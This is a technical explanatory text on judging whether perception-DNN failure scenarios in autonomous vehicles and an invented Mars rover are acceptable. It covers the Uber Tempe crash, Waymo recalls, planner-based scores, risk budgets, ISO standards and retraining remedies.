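| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left of the car |
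| 1.5 | unknown object | nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

The errors were dangerous because the software used an object's classification to predict its path. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer detect that the object was moving sideways. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened.

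By then the car could not stop within its designers' limits, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second squared each second. At about 44 mph, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop under those limits. It was about 47 metres from her 2.5 seconds before the impact, but only 22 metres from her at 1.2 seconds. A correct prediction when the software first took her for a bicycle would have been just in time, if the brakes had responded without delay.

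The designers feared that false alarms about phantom objects would cause extreme manoeuvres, so they programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the danger or the operator took over. The car also wouldn't brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. It hit the woman at 39 mph. If full braking at the permitted 7 metres per second squared had taken effect immediately, 1.2 seconds before the collision, it would have hit her at under 20 mph.

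Phantom objects can be dangerous even if no vehicle ever brakes for one, because engineers may suppress them with a delay or filter that also slows the system's reaction to real objects. Before a team accepts a cluster of phantom objects, it should check whether anyone has added such a delay or filter and how it affects the response to real objects.

The operator could have prevented the crash, but she was looking down from about six seconds until one second before the impact. She had spent 34 per cent of her driving time on the public road looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety management as one of the contributing factors.

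Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. When the company then simulated the crash with a newer version, the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation is good evidence that the crash was avoidable, but Uber ran it itself, and it doesn't show how much each change contributed because several things had changed at once.

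Mistaking a person pushing a bicycle for a bicycle could kill someone, because a change of class erases the object's history. An engineer who didn't know this might well inspect five such failures in a cluster and consider them mild, since the software had located the object correctly and only got its class wrong.

### When the first reaction is right

Some recent recalls concern cars that reacted correctly at first and then did something dangerous. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its robotaxis stopped for school buses but could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The DNN could detect the bus in every image and so pass a single-image test despite this behaviour.

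In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes how an empty robotaxi encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in April. The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual, although it could have misjudged the water's depth, or judged it correctly and planned poorly. A DNN that labels pixels may correctly classify water and still omit information the planner needs, such as its depth.

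The next month, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving (NHTSA, 2026). Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Two more recalls followed in November, over closed freeway lanes and manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). All these recalls apply to the complete driving system, so we can't tell from them how often a perception error was to blame. They do show that a team has to follow a scenario past the moment when the DNN first detects the object.

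### Why equal scores can hide unequal dangers

A missed rock and a phantom rock get the same mIoU, and a dangerous error can get the same mIoU as one that has no effect. In a made-up example, an image of 1,000 pixels has 760 of soil, 200 of sky and 40 of rock. The DNN could miss a 10-pixel rock in the rover's path, or it could blur the horizon and label 42 pixels of sky as soil.

| | Missed rock in the path | Blurred horizon |
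|---|---|---|
| Overlap for rock | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Overlap for soil | 760 / 770 = 0.99 | 760 / 802 = 0.95 |
| Overlap for sky | 1.00 | 158 / 200 = 0.79 |
| mIoU | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pixels labelled correctly | 99.0% | 95.8% |
| What the rover may do | drive into the rock | nothing different |

Both outputs have the same mIoU, and the dangerous one has a higher share of correct pixels. The mIoU corrects for the size of each class, but not for where an error is or what the rover would do as a result.

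Engineers can add this information with weights. If $y_p$ is the true class of pixel $p$ and $\hat y_p$ the predicted one, a weighted cost is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_p w(p)\;c(y_p,\hat y_p)$$

Here $w(p)$ is larger for pixels in or near the path, and $c$ is larger for dangerous confusions and zero for correct labels. Suppose pixels in the path count five times as much as others, and labelling rock as soil is weighted ten times as heavily as other errors. The missed rock then scores 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 and the blurred horizon 42.

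Such a penalty still depends on how many pixels an object fills. A rock twice as far away fills about a quarter as many, so the weights must account for distance if the team wants to measure errors per rock rather than per pixel.

Kees and colleagues mention several ways researchers have refined the weighting for pedestrians. Some treat phantom pedestrians as more critical when they are close to the camera, others use the estimated time to a collision, and others give less importance to pedestrians hidden behind someone else.

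Weights based only on the planned path can mislead when objects move. In Tempe, the software did not place the woman even partly in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact. A score that ignored everything outside the path would have ignored how she was classified while the car could still have stopped. For moving objects, the weights should cover everywhere the object could reach before the vehicle does.

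### Using the planner to score the DNN

Instead of choosing weights by hand, engineers can run the planning software on the DNN's output and see whether the plan changes. In 2020 Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a score of this kind for self-driving cars. They trained a planner that gives a probability for each place where the car might be at each moment in the near future. They ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measured how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

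$$\text{score} = \sum_t \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the probability of place $x$ at time $t$ with the true objects, and $q_t(x)$ is the probability with the detected ones. If an error doesn't affect the plan, the score is zero. The researchers also showed people scenes in which the planner-based score and a standard one differed on which detection errors were worse, and people agreed with the planner-based score 79 per cent of the time.

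We can apply the same idea to the invented rover by letting it choose once between going straight on, left or right:

| Error | Plan with the true objects | Plan with the DNN's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred horizon | straight 90%, left 5%, right 5% | the same | 0 |
| Missed rock | straight 2%, left 49%, right 49% | straight 90%, left 5%, right 5% | 2.2 |
| Phantom rock | straight 90%, left 5%, right 5% | straight 2%, left 49%, right 49% | 3.2 |

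The score correctly ignores the horizon, but it rates the phantom rock as worse than the missed one. It measures how much the plan changes, and a needless detour is a large change. A hazard analysis needs to know what happens when the rover carries out the plan on the real ground. Let $J$ be the cost of following a plan in the true surroundings. The cost of the error is then

$$\text{harm} = J(\text{plan from the DNN's output}) - J(\text{plan from the true objects})$$

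If the penalty is 1,000 for hitting a rock and 3 for a detour, the missed rock scores 1,000 − 3 = 997 and the phantom rock 3 − 0 = 3. These penalties are invented, and a team that uses this formula has to justify its own. Ivanovic and Pavone have since proposed scores that account for the planner and such unequal outcomes, and reported that these predict a model's performance in use better than the usual scores.

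Planner-based scores need the true objects, so the rover team can compute them only for images it has labelled or images from a simulator with label maps. The scores also depend on the planner, so an error that used to be harmless may start to matter if the team replaces its planning software, even if the DNN hasn't changed.

### Testing the whole loop

All these scores evaluate one moment at a time. In *closed-loop* simulation, the DNN's output moves the simulated vehicle, which changes the next image, so errors can accumulate or cancel out. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) recommended simulated tests of the whole system after workshops with automotive experts in Sweden.

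A small, constant steering error can be more dangerous than a larger one that keeps changing direction. Suppose a car with a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1 and a wheelbase of 2.8 metres is driving straight at 72 km/h. If the steering wheel is constantly one degree off and nothing corrects it, the car drifts 0.85 metres sideways in 3.2 seconds, enough to take a car of average width to the edge of its lane. If the error is ten degrees but switches between left and right every tenth of a second, the car drifts only 0.27 metres in the same time. Neither error would count as a failure under the limit of 10.3 degrees that Attaoui and colleagues used for their steering DNN.

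In 2020 and 2021, Haq, Shin, Nejati and Briand compared tests on recorded images with closed-loop simulation, using DNNs that steer a car directly from camera images. Large errors in the image tests always led to serious safety violations in simulation. But the simulation also revealed many violations that the image tests missed, partly because small errors accumulated. The researchers could not identify situations in which the image tests would be accurate enough to replace simulation. In an earlier study, Codevilla and colleagues found that two driving models with the same average error could differ greatly in how well they drove.

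A 2023 replication by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella was more favourable to image tests. They tested DNNs in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car, and found that errors on images agreed with failures of the whole system when the labels were accurate, the images resembled those from the drive, and the researchers looked at the moments just before the failure. Image tests may therefore be more informative than the earlier results suggest, but the right moments are hard to pick before anyone has seen the system fail.

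These studies may not apply directly to a rover. Their DNNs steered the vehicle directly, whereas the rover's DNN only labels the ground and separate software plans the path. A large labelling error may not affect that path, as with the blurred horizon, so the finding that large errors always led to violations probably doesn't apply to the rover. It is safer to plan for the opposite finding, that image tests miss dangerous behaviour.

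The rover team can test a cluster by driving the simulated rover through similar scenes twice, once with the DNN's labels and once with the correct ones. If the rover hits a rock only when it uses the DNN's labels, the error caused the collision. If the DNN's labels only make its route longer, the team can measure the detour instead of guessing that it is slight. The team should vary the starting point, light and rock sizes from one pair of drives to the next, since a rock that the rover narrowly passes in one pair may be in its way in another. If none of 60 randomly chosen drives with the DNN's labels ends in a collision, the team can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of such drives would, at least in the simulator.

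Unlike the comparison, checking for collisions doesn't need correct labels. Attaoui and Pastore note that PANGU, the space simulator without label maps, can simulate a rover moving over a detailed surface. The team could use the shape of that surface to check whether the rover touches a rock.

A GAN makes such a drive harder to interpret, because it may draw a small rock in one image and leave it out of the next. The DNN's output would then flicker for a reason that doesn't exist on Mars. Comparing the drive with one that uses the simulator's raw images would help the team notice this, although the DNN may also make different errors on those less realistic images.

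## Deciding whether a failure scenario is acceptable

Simulated drives can show what a rover would do with a wrong label map, but not whether the error is acceptable, because an error that could wreck the rover may be tolerable if it almost never happens. Attaoui and Pastore would accept errors that are harmless or that arise only in unlikely situations, but they do not define how unlikely a situation has to be.

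Engineers can make the decision explicit by estimating how often a failure scenario leads to a hazard:

$$r = e \times p_{\text{error}} \times p_{\text{hazard}}$$

The exposure $e$ is the number of times per kilometre that the rover encounters the situation. $p_{\text{error}}$ is the share of those encounters in which the DNN makes the error, and $p_{\text{hazard}}$ is the chance that the error leads to a hazard.

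Severity determines how large $r$ may be, since a team can tolerate more needless stops than collisions. Controllability is part of $p_{\text{hazard}}$. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so only the rover can prevent the harm in time. In the rates below, a hazard therefore means that the rover is about to hit something or get stuck and nothing on board will stop it.

In the invented case, the team allows a total of 0.001 hazards per kilometre that could end the mission. Over a mission of 30 kilometres, that is a 3 per cent chance of at least one. All the figures in this table are invented too:

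| Failure scenario | Encounters per km | Chance of error | Chance of hazard after an error | Hazards per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant rocks that the DNN misses | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Large rocks that it labels as bedrock | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Sand that it labels as rock | 5 | 0.5 | no direct harm | depends on the detours |

The rover meets only one large rock that could be mistaken for bedrock every 20 kilometres, but this scenario uses four times the whole budget. Over 30 kilometres, it has an 11 per cent chance of causing at least one hazard, so the team cannot accept it. The distant rocks fit within the budget but use 60 per cent of it.

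### Risk classes in ISO 26262

For cars, ISO 26262 provides a coarser way to combine such factors. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, using classes that NHTSA reproduces in a safety study of lane-centring systems:

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no injuries | incredible | controllable in general |
| 1 | light or moderate injuries | very low probability | simply controllable |
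| 2 | severe injuries, survival probable | low probability | normally controllable |
| 3 | life-threatening or fatal injuries | medium probability | difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | – | high probability | – |

The ratings determine the hazard's *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL). According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers can find the level by adding the three class numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A hazard with a lower sum, or with any class number of zero, gets no level.

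Suppose a car fails to detect pedestrians in a city, a failure rated S3 and E4. If an attentive driver can normally brake in time (C2), the sum is 9 and the level is C. Without a driver (C3), the sum is 10 and the level is D.

An ASIL determines how rigorously engineers have to develop and check a function, not whether a failure is acceptable. It also doesn't depend on how often the DNN makes the error, so a scenario gets the same level whether the DNN fails in it 1 per cent or 90 per cent of the time. Because the severity classes measure injuries to people, every hazard to a Mars rover would rate S0 and get no level, so a rover team would have to define its own severity scale.

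Phantom objects can end up in the top class, level D, because they can cause unwanted braking. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking among its examples of that level, alongside airbags that deploy for no reason. A team should therefore check what rating the braking would get before assuming that phantom objects are harmless.

The lane-centring study shows how much the rating can depend on the driver. The analysts rated each hazard in 48 driving situations and kept the worst result, as ISO 26262 requires. If the system steers too little and the car leaves its lane, the rating is B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one. In one experiment they cite, distracted drivers took about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, but other studies suggest that drivers need about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. The standard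 has no clear guidance on controllability for highly automated cars, so the analysts assumed the worst class for them.

### Acceptance criteria in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 is closer to the rover team's budget. A 2021 draft, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, defines an *acceptance criterion* as one "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". The criterion can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour or accidents per kilometre, a principle, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or a comparison. In a comparison, for example, engineers might limit how hard a lane-keeping system can push a car off course by comparing the push to a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to handle.

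ISO's published contents list shows that the final version has separate clauses on the remaining risk from known and from unknown hazardous scenarios. Clusters can help only with the known scenarios.

A criterion is useful only if a team can show that it meets it. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) therefore distinguishes the acceptance criterion from the *validation target*, which is the number of hours or miles of testing needed to show that the system meets the criterion. If hazards occur independently and none occurs in testing, the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence is

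$$\text{distance} = \frac{\ln 20}{\text{limit}} \approx \frac{3}{0.001\text{ per km}} = 3{,}000\text{ km}$$

No team will drive a rover 3,000 kilometres before approving the software, so most of this evidence has to come from simulation. Car makers usually derive their criterion from databases of fatal crashes or studies of everyday driving. A rover team has no comparable data and would have to start from how much risk of losing the mission its sponsors are willing to accept.

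ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is the newest of the three documents, though ISO has already marked it for revision. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on reaching an acceptably low risk. Each team therefore has to argue that the AI in its own project is safe enough. Hazard and risk analysis is outside the document's scope and remains part of the safety work on the whole vehicle, so a team that has only a DNN and its clusters cannot fully decide under this document whether a failure scenario is acceptable.

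### A published assessment of DNN weaknesses

Pavlitska and colleagues offer one of the few worked examples of rating DNN problems in this way. They took five general weaknesses, such as poor performance in unfamiliar conditions and slow output, and rated the severity, exposure and controllability of a hazard each could cause. They then rated the impact and feasibility of nine attacks that could exploit these weaknesses.

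Five of the nine attacks were rated high risk, three medium and one low. The researchers chose to reduce the risk for all but the low-risk attack, in which slow output delays the planning software. They accepted that risk "with monitoring", mainly because the attack would be hard to carry out.

In their safety analysis, the researchers rate slow output as much more serious, because it keeps the car from braking in time and the driver cannot take over quickly enough. They set a safety goal to prevent it. Both ratings can be right, because a delay that is hard to cause deliberately can still happen by accident. But someone who read only the security table might conclude that the delay was acceptable.

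Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a panel of experts. They also rated whole categories of weakness, and a category like "unfamiliar conditions" could include both rippled sand and shadowed rocks. Their analysis therefore shows how to structure the decision, but not how to judge a particular cluster.

### Showing that a situation is rare

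Because cluster sizes are not frequencies, engineers need field data to accept a failure as rare. The large rocks would fit the budget if the exposure were low enough:

$$e \le \frac{0.001}{0.4 \times 0.2} = 0.0125 \text{ per km}$$

That is one rock every 80 kilometres. To be 95 per cent confident that such rocks are no more common than this, the team would need about 240 kilometres of terrain without one. Images from orbit might cover that distance if the rocks are large enough to show.

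An average can also mislead, because rocks tend to occur in groups. A rover may meet none for 50 kilometres and then enter a field with ten per kilometre, where the large rocks would cause 10 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.8 hazards per kilometre. A team that accepts the failure because such rocks are rare should keep the rover out of areas where they are common.

### The missing denominator

To calculate $p_{\text{error}}$, engineers have to divide the number of failures by the total number of images of the situation, including those the DNN got right. A cluster contains only failures, so 32 missed distant rocks could mean an error rate of 1 per cent or 100 per cent.

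An ORBIT archive cannot supply the missing images, because the program keeps only the worst of several similar ones. If it generates ten nearly identical views of a rock and the DNN misses the rock in three, the archive will probably keep only one of those three. An error rate of 30 per cent would then look like 100 per cent. Saving every image the search generates would not solve the problem, because the search moves towards images on which the DNN seems likely to fail.

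The team can instead write the description first, then generate images that fit it, choosing all other settings at random. If the DNN misses the rock in 30 of 100 such images, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is 21 to 40 per cent. Someone has to check all 100, since the error rate depends on the correct outputs as well as the errors.

Exposure and error rate must refer to the same description. Suppose the rover meets 0.2 distant rocks per kilometre and the DNN misses 30 per cent of them, which makes 0.06 errors per kilometre. Most of these errors, 0.056 per kilometre, involve rocks in shadow, which the rover meets 0.07 times per kilometre and the DNN misses 80 per cent of the time. If an engineer multiplies the exposure to shadowed distant rocks by the error rate for all distant rocks, the result is 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.021, about a third of the true figure. Both inputs are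 correct, so an auditor has to compare their definitions to find the mistake.

### Showing that an error is harmless

An error is harmless only in combination with a particular planner, speed and environment. In the invented case, missing a distant rock rarely matters because the rover photographs the rock again as it approaches. Suppose it takes two more images in time to stop, and the DNN has a 10 per cent chance of missing the rock in each. This gives the 0.01 in the table, but only under favourable assumptions:

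| After the first miss | Chance of hazard | Hazards per km |
|---|---|---|
| The rover takes two more images, and the misses are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| It takes two more, but a miss in one makes a miss in the next 50% likely | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.003 |
| It drives twice as far between images and takes only one more | 0.1 | 0.006 |

The last row could result from a software update that makes the rover faster. The DNN and its clusters would be unchanged, but the accepted failure would now use six times the total budget.

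Errors in a failure scenario tend to persist, as in the example of the driver alarm, so it is risky to assume they are independent. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives an example in which a car compensates for errors by taking a majority vote over several images. Even if errors are independent, a vote that helps on average can make a failure scenario worse. If a DNN detects a pedestrian in 80 per cent of images, a vote over five images raises this to 94 per cent, but in a failure scenario in which it detects the pedestrian in only 30 per cent of images, the same vote lowers the rate to 16 per cent.

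The team can measure the chance of a hazard by starting simulated drives from randomly chosen missed rocks, but 60 drives without a hazard are not enough. The chance could still be as high as 0.049, which would make the rate for distant rocks 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.049 = 0.0029, nearly three times the budget. The team would need 299 drives without a hazard to support the figure of 0.01.

Errors that seem harmless need even more evidence if they are frequent. The DNN labels sand as rock 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 times per kilometre, and each time the rover makes a detour. If one detour in 10,000 ends in sand soft enough to trap the rover, it gets trapped 0.00025 times per kilometre, a quarter of the budget. If one in 1,000 does, the rate is 0.0025, which is 2.5 times the budget. To show that these detours stay within the budget, the team would have to simulate about 7,500 of them without the rover getting stuck,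 in a simulator that models soft sand realistically. The team could instead allow such detours only where a map shows firm ground.

### Adding the scenarios together

Scenarios that are acceptable alone can exceed the budget together. Suppose rocks in glare and half-buried rocks each cause 0.0003 hazards per kilometre. With the distant rocks, the total is 0.0012, which exceeds the budget of 0.001 even though no single scenario does. The team has to reduce at least one of the three rates, and can choose the easiest to fix rather than the largest.

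Checking each cluster separately against the budget is also unsafe because a clustering algorithm can split one scenario into many clusters. In the comparison of 99 pipelines, the recommended pipeline produced about six clusters for each planted cause. If it split the large rocks evenly into six, each cluster would account for 0.00067 hazards per kilometre and pass, but the scenario would still cause 0.004. Engineers should therefore merge clusters with the same description and error before comparing them with the budget. Counting the full exposure once for each of the six clusters would overstate the scenario's hazard sixfold.

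The estimates are also uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If all three figures for the distant rocks are half their true values, the true rate is eight times the estimate, or 0.0048. The team should calculate each scenario's rate twice, once with its best estimates and once with cautious ones.

### Four possible verdicts

| Verdict | When it applies | Rover example |
|---|---|---|
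| Accept | the error doesn't change what the rover does, or even the cautious estimate fits in the remaining budget | a blurred horizon |
| Accept with conditions | the error is tolerable only at a stated speed, with a stated planner or on stated terrain | sand labelled as rock, where there is firm ground for a detour |
| Gather more evidence | the best estimate fits but the cautious one doesn't | distant rocks, after only 60 simulated drives |
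| Treat | even the best estimate exceeds the remaining budget | large rocks labelled as bedrock |

If 299 drives without a hazard support the figure for the distant rocks, the team can accept this failure scenario, provided the rover still takes two more images before it reaches a rock. Until then, the team should treat the scenario as rejected, because otherwise gathering more evidence could become a way to accept a failure without saying so.

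Each scenario the team accepts reduces the remaining budget, so the order of decisions matters. If the team judges clusters one by one, the early ones may use up budget that later ones need more. It is better to estimate all the scenarios first and then decide on them together.

### Failures that belong to no cluster

The team also has to assess the noise points. If six of them showed a missed rock, the team could not estimate an error rate from any of the six, because each is a single image. The team should gather more evidence by generating random images with similar simulator settings and checking how often the DNN fails on them.

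The archive may also be missing some scenarios. To estimate how common these are, the team can collect failures from randomly chosen simulated drives and compare them with its list of scenarios. If 4 of 100 such failures fit none of the descriptions, about 4 per cent of all failures come from outside the list, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 10 per cent. The team should reserve part of the budget for these unlisted failures. It should also trace what those four would have caused, because even a small share of the failures can include the most dangerous ones.

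### Who should decide

Attaoui and Pastore leave the decision to "engineers". The people who trained the DNN know its errors best, but they may not know how the planner reacts to them or how well the rover copes with soft sand. They can supply the error rates, while the people responsible for the safety of the whole rover estimate the consequences and decide. ISO/PAS 8800 divides the work in the same way, leaving hazard analysis to the vehicle level.

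A second group should check the result. ISO 26262 includes safety reviews and audits, according to Borg and colleagues, and independent assessors from certification bodies may also examine a system. It also helps if two people estimate the uncertain figures separately before discussing them. If one puts the chance of a hazard at 0.01 and the other at 0.1, the disagreement alone is a reason to gather more evidence.

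### Whether a model could decide

A vision-language model could be used to judge whether the error in each image of every cluster is dangerous. A test from October 2026 suggests that some current models would often get this wrong even when they detect the relevant detail. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made 60 pairs of images that differed only in one small region, such as a traffic light that was red in only one of the images. They asked three models whether the accompanying request, such as "Can I cross now?", was safe for each image. They used a separate question to test whether the model had detected the difference.

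| | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the model saw the difference | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Pairs in which it judged both images correctly | 28 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Unsafe images that it judged safe | 24 of 60 | 39 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
| Safe images that it judged unsafe | 8 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

InternVL3 got 15 of the 60 pairs right, the same as tossing a coin for each image would get on average. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it had correctly answered the question about the difference. An accurate description of an image therefore does not show that the model's safety verdict is right.

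The researchers traced the problem to how information about the hazard moves inside the model from the image to the text that follows it. Strengthening that connection raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 of 180. The fix requires access to the model's attention weights, and the models still misjudged almost half of the pairs.

These results may not apply to the strongest models, since all three models were open-weight and had at most 32 billion parameters. Two newer models the researchers tested, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, also detected the hazard in most of the unsafe images they classified as safe. The images showed everyday scenes, so teams would need to test any model on their own failure images.

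Better judgement about images would not be enough, because neither a person nor a model can determine exposure, error rate or the planner's response from five images. A model that had the field data and could run the simulator could do more, but the team would have to check its calculations as it would an engineer's.

A model can still be useful as a second check. The three models' safety scores were better than the verdicts based on them. Given one safe and one unsafe image chosen at random, the models scored the safe one higher 77 to 83 per cent of the time. A team could use these scores to choose which accepted clusters to review first. It should let a model trigger a review but never cancel one, because the models missed 43 per cent of the unsafe images.

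### What to record

An auditor needs enough information to repeat the calculation and to know when it stops being valid. For the distant rocks, the record might contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario and error | rocks more than 20 metres away that the DNN labels as sand |
| Versions | DNN, planner, simulator and clustering settings |
| Images | all 32 in the cluster, the five that engineers inspected, and the random seed |
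| Exposure | 0.2 per km, with the route data behind it |
| Error rate | 30 of 100 random images that fit the description |
| Chance of hazard | no hazard in 299 simulated drives |
| Share of the budget | 0.0006 of 0.001 as the best estimate, 0.0008 with a 40 per cent error rate |
| Conditions | the rover takes at least two more images before it reaches the rock |
| Reasons to reopen | a new DNN or planner, a higher speed, or a rockier route |
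| Decision | verdict, names, date and any dissent |

The auditor can check such a record by drawing five other images from the cluster and seeing whether they fit the description. Records of rejected scenarios are also worth keeping because they show where the team set the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable failures.

The records then become evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a dissertation on pedestrian detection, Gauerhof explains that this argument has to show the remaining risk is within an acceptable limit. Gauerhof also points out in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* that a DNN with a lower average score can be safe if it meets the safety requirements, while the best-scoring one may not be good enough.

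The verdicts fit naturally into AMLAS, whose users predict the DNN's errors and document them in an "erroneous behaviour log". They then argue that these errors will not violate the safety requirements, which involves showing that the system can detect dangerous errors in operation and respond acceptably. They also have to justify that they have identified enough of the possible errors, and the checks on noise points and unknown scenarios are as important for this as the clusters.

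For the distant rocks, the claim would be that missing one does not lead to a collision as long as the rover takes two more images. The simulated drives support that claim, and a program on the rover can check that the rover takes the images. If it doesn't, the rover needs a safe response, such as stopping until it has taken them.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a DNN that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. The full AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of evidence, and the error log is only one of them. Even sound verdicts on the clusters are therefore a small part of the case for letting a vehicle drive.

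## Treating the scenarios that are not accepted, then checking again

In the invented rover case, the large rocks that the DNN labels as bedrock cause an estimated 0.004 hazards per kilometre. If the team accepts the distant rocks, it has 0.0004 hazards per kilometre left in its budget, so it must make hazards from the large rocks ten times rarer. It can reduce how often the rover meets such rocks, how often the DNN mislabels them, or how often the error leads to a hazard. Retraining mainly affects how often the DNN mislabels them.

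### Matching the remedy to the cause

The gaze clusters that Fahmy and colleagues found need different remedies. More training images may help when the gaze is close to the boundary between two directions, but the network needs a new output class for eyes looking straight ahead. Other images showed unlikely face positions that the researchers could not stop the simulator from producing, so a better simulator is needed. Attaoui and colleagues therefore advise engineers to look for problems such as missing classes before they retrain.

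| What the cluster shows | Possible remedy | What should fall |
|---|---|---|
| A situation that is rare in the training data | label more such images and retrain | error rate |
| A correct answer that the DNN cannot give | add an output class, retrain, and adapt the planner to it | error rate |
| An artefact of the simulator or GAN | correct the image source | false entries in the list of scenarios |
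| Too little information in the image, as in darkness | add radar, lidar or another camera | chance of a hazard after an error |
| Failures confined to certain terrain or light | avoid those conditions, or drive more slowly | exposure, or chance of a hazard |
| A problem that the vehicle can recognise while driving | stop or switch to another system | chance of a hazard after an error |

The team can combine remedies. If retraining halves the error rate for the large rocks to 0.2 and a second sensor detects 80 per cent of those that the DNN still misses, the rate becomes 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0004 per kilometre, which just meets the limit. But the 80 per cent must be measured on the rocks the DNN misses, because a second camera may perform poorly in the same light as the first. With neither remedy, the team would have to find a route with no more than one such rock every 200 kilometres.

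### Accepting more false alarms when the image is poor

Kees and colleagues tested a remedy that works while the vehicle is driving and does not require retraining the detector. An object detector gives each detection a confidence score, and a program discards detections that score below a threshold. They lower this threshold when an image's quality differs from that of the training images, so that the detector misses fewer pedestrians, although it also raises more false alarms.

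To judge quality, they measure properties such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. A small separate network turns these into a score $L$, which is higher the more typical the values are of the training images. The threshold is

$$\text{threshold} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\big(0.15\,(L-33)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{capped at } 0.7$$

An image with a score of 33, roughly the median for the training images, gets a threshold of 0.5, while an image with a score of 23 gets a threshold of 0.05.

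The table compares this with a fixed threshold of 0.7 for two detectors. Recall is the share of pedestrians found, and precision is the share of detections that are real. Both are averaged per image.

| | YOLO, fixed | YOLO, adjusted | DETR, fixed | DETR, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.605 | 0.627 |
| Precision | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

For YOLO, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25. This is worthwhile if missed pedestrians are much worse than false detections, but YOLO still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image. The researchers did not report results for a lower fixed threshold, which might have done as well. They also did not test how a car would respond to the extra false detections, though they note that the system would always detect a pedestrian on a completely corrupted image, so the car would never set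 off.

Kees and colleagues call their system "fail-degraded" because it keeps working with reduced performance, and contrast it with a fallback such as switching from camera to lidar. A rover could use the same quality score to trigger a fallback, such as stopping. However, the score describes the whole image, so it would barely change if one small rock were in shadow in an otherwise clear scene. It also rated simulated street scenes as very different from real ones, so a rover team could not simply set the threshold in a simulator.

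### Using clusters to choose training images

For retraining, HUDD and SAFE start with a large pool of unlabelled images and select those that resemble known failures, so that engineers label only these. HUDD assigns each image in the pool to the cluster that contains the most similar failing image, judged by heatmaps. The number it selects for cluster $C_i$ is

$$U_i = s \times T \times (1-A) \times \frac{|C_i|}{n}$$

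$T$ is the size of the test set, $A$ the DNN's accuracy on it, $n$ the number of failing images, and $s$ a factor reflecting the labelling budget, which the researchers set to 0.3. For the head-pose DNN, the total over all clusters is 0.3 × 2,825 × 0.5593 = 474 images, selected from a pool of 4,700. A cluster with 100 of the 1,580 failing images would receive 30 of the 474. Fahmy and colleagues report selecting 481 images, and rounding up in each of the 17 clusters could explain the difference.

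HUDD then duplicates images until every cluster has as many as the largest cluster, which had 41 for head pose. It adds these images to the original training data and continues training the DNN from its existing weights.

The quota depends on how many failures a cluster contains, not on how dangerous they are. A cluster of eight failing images would receive two or three new ones, and repeating these until there are 41 gives them more weight without adding variety. A rover team could set its quotas by severity instead.

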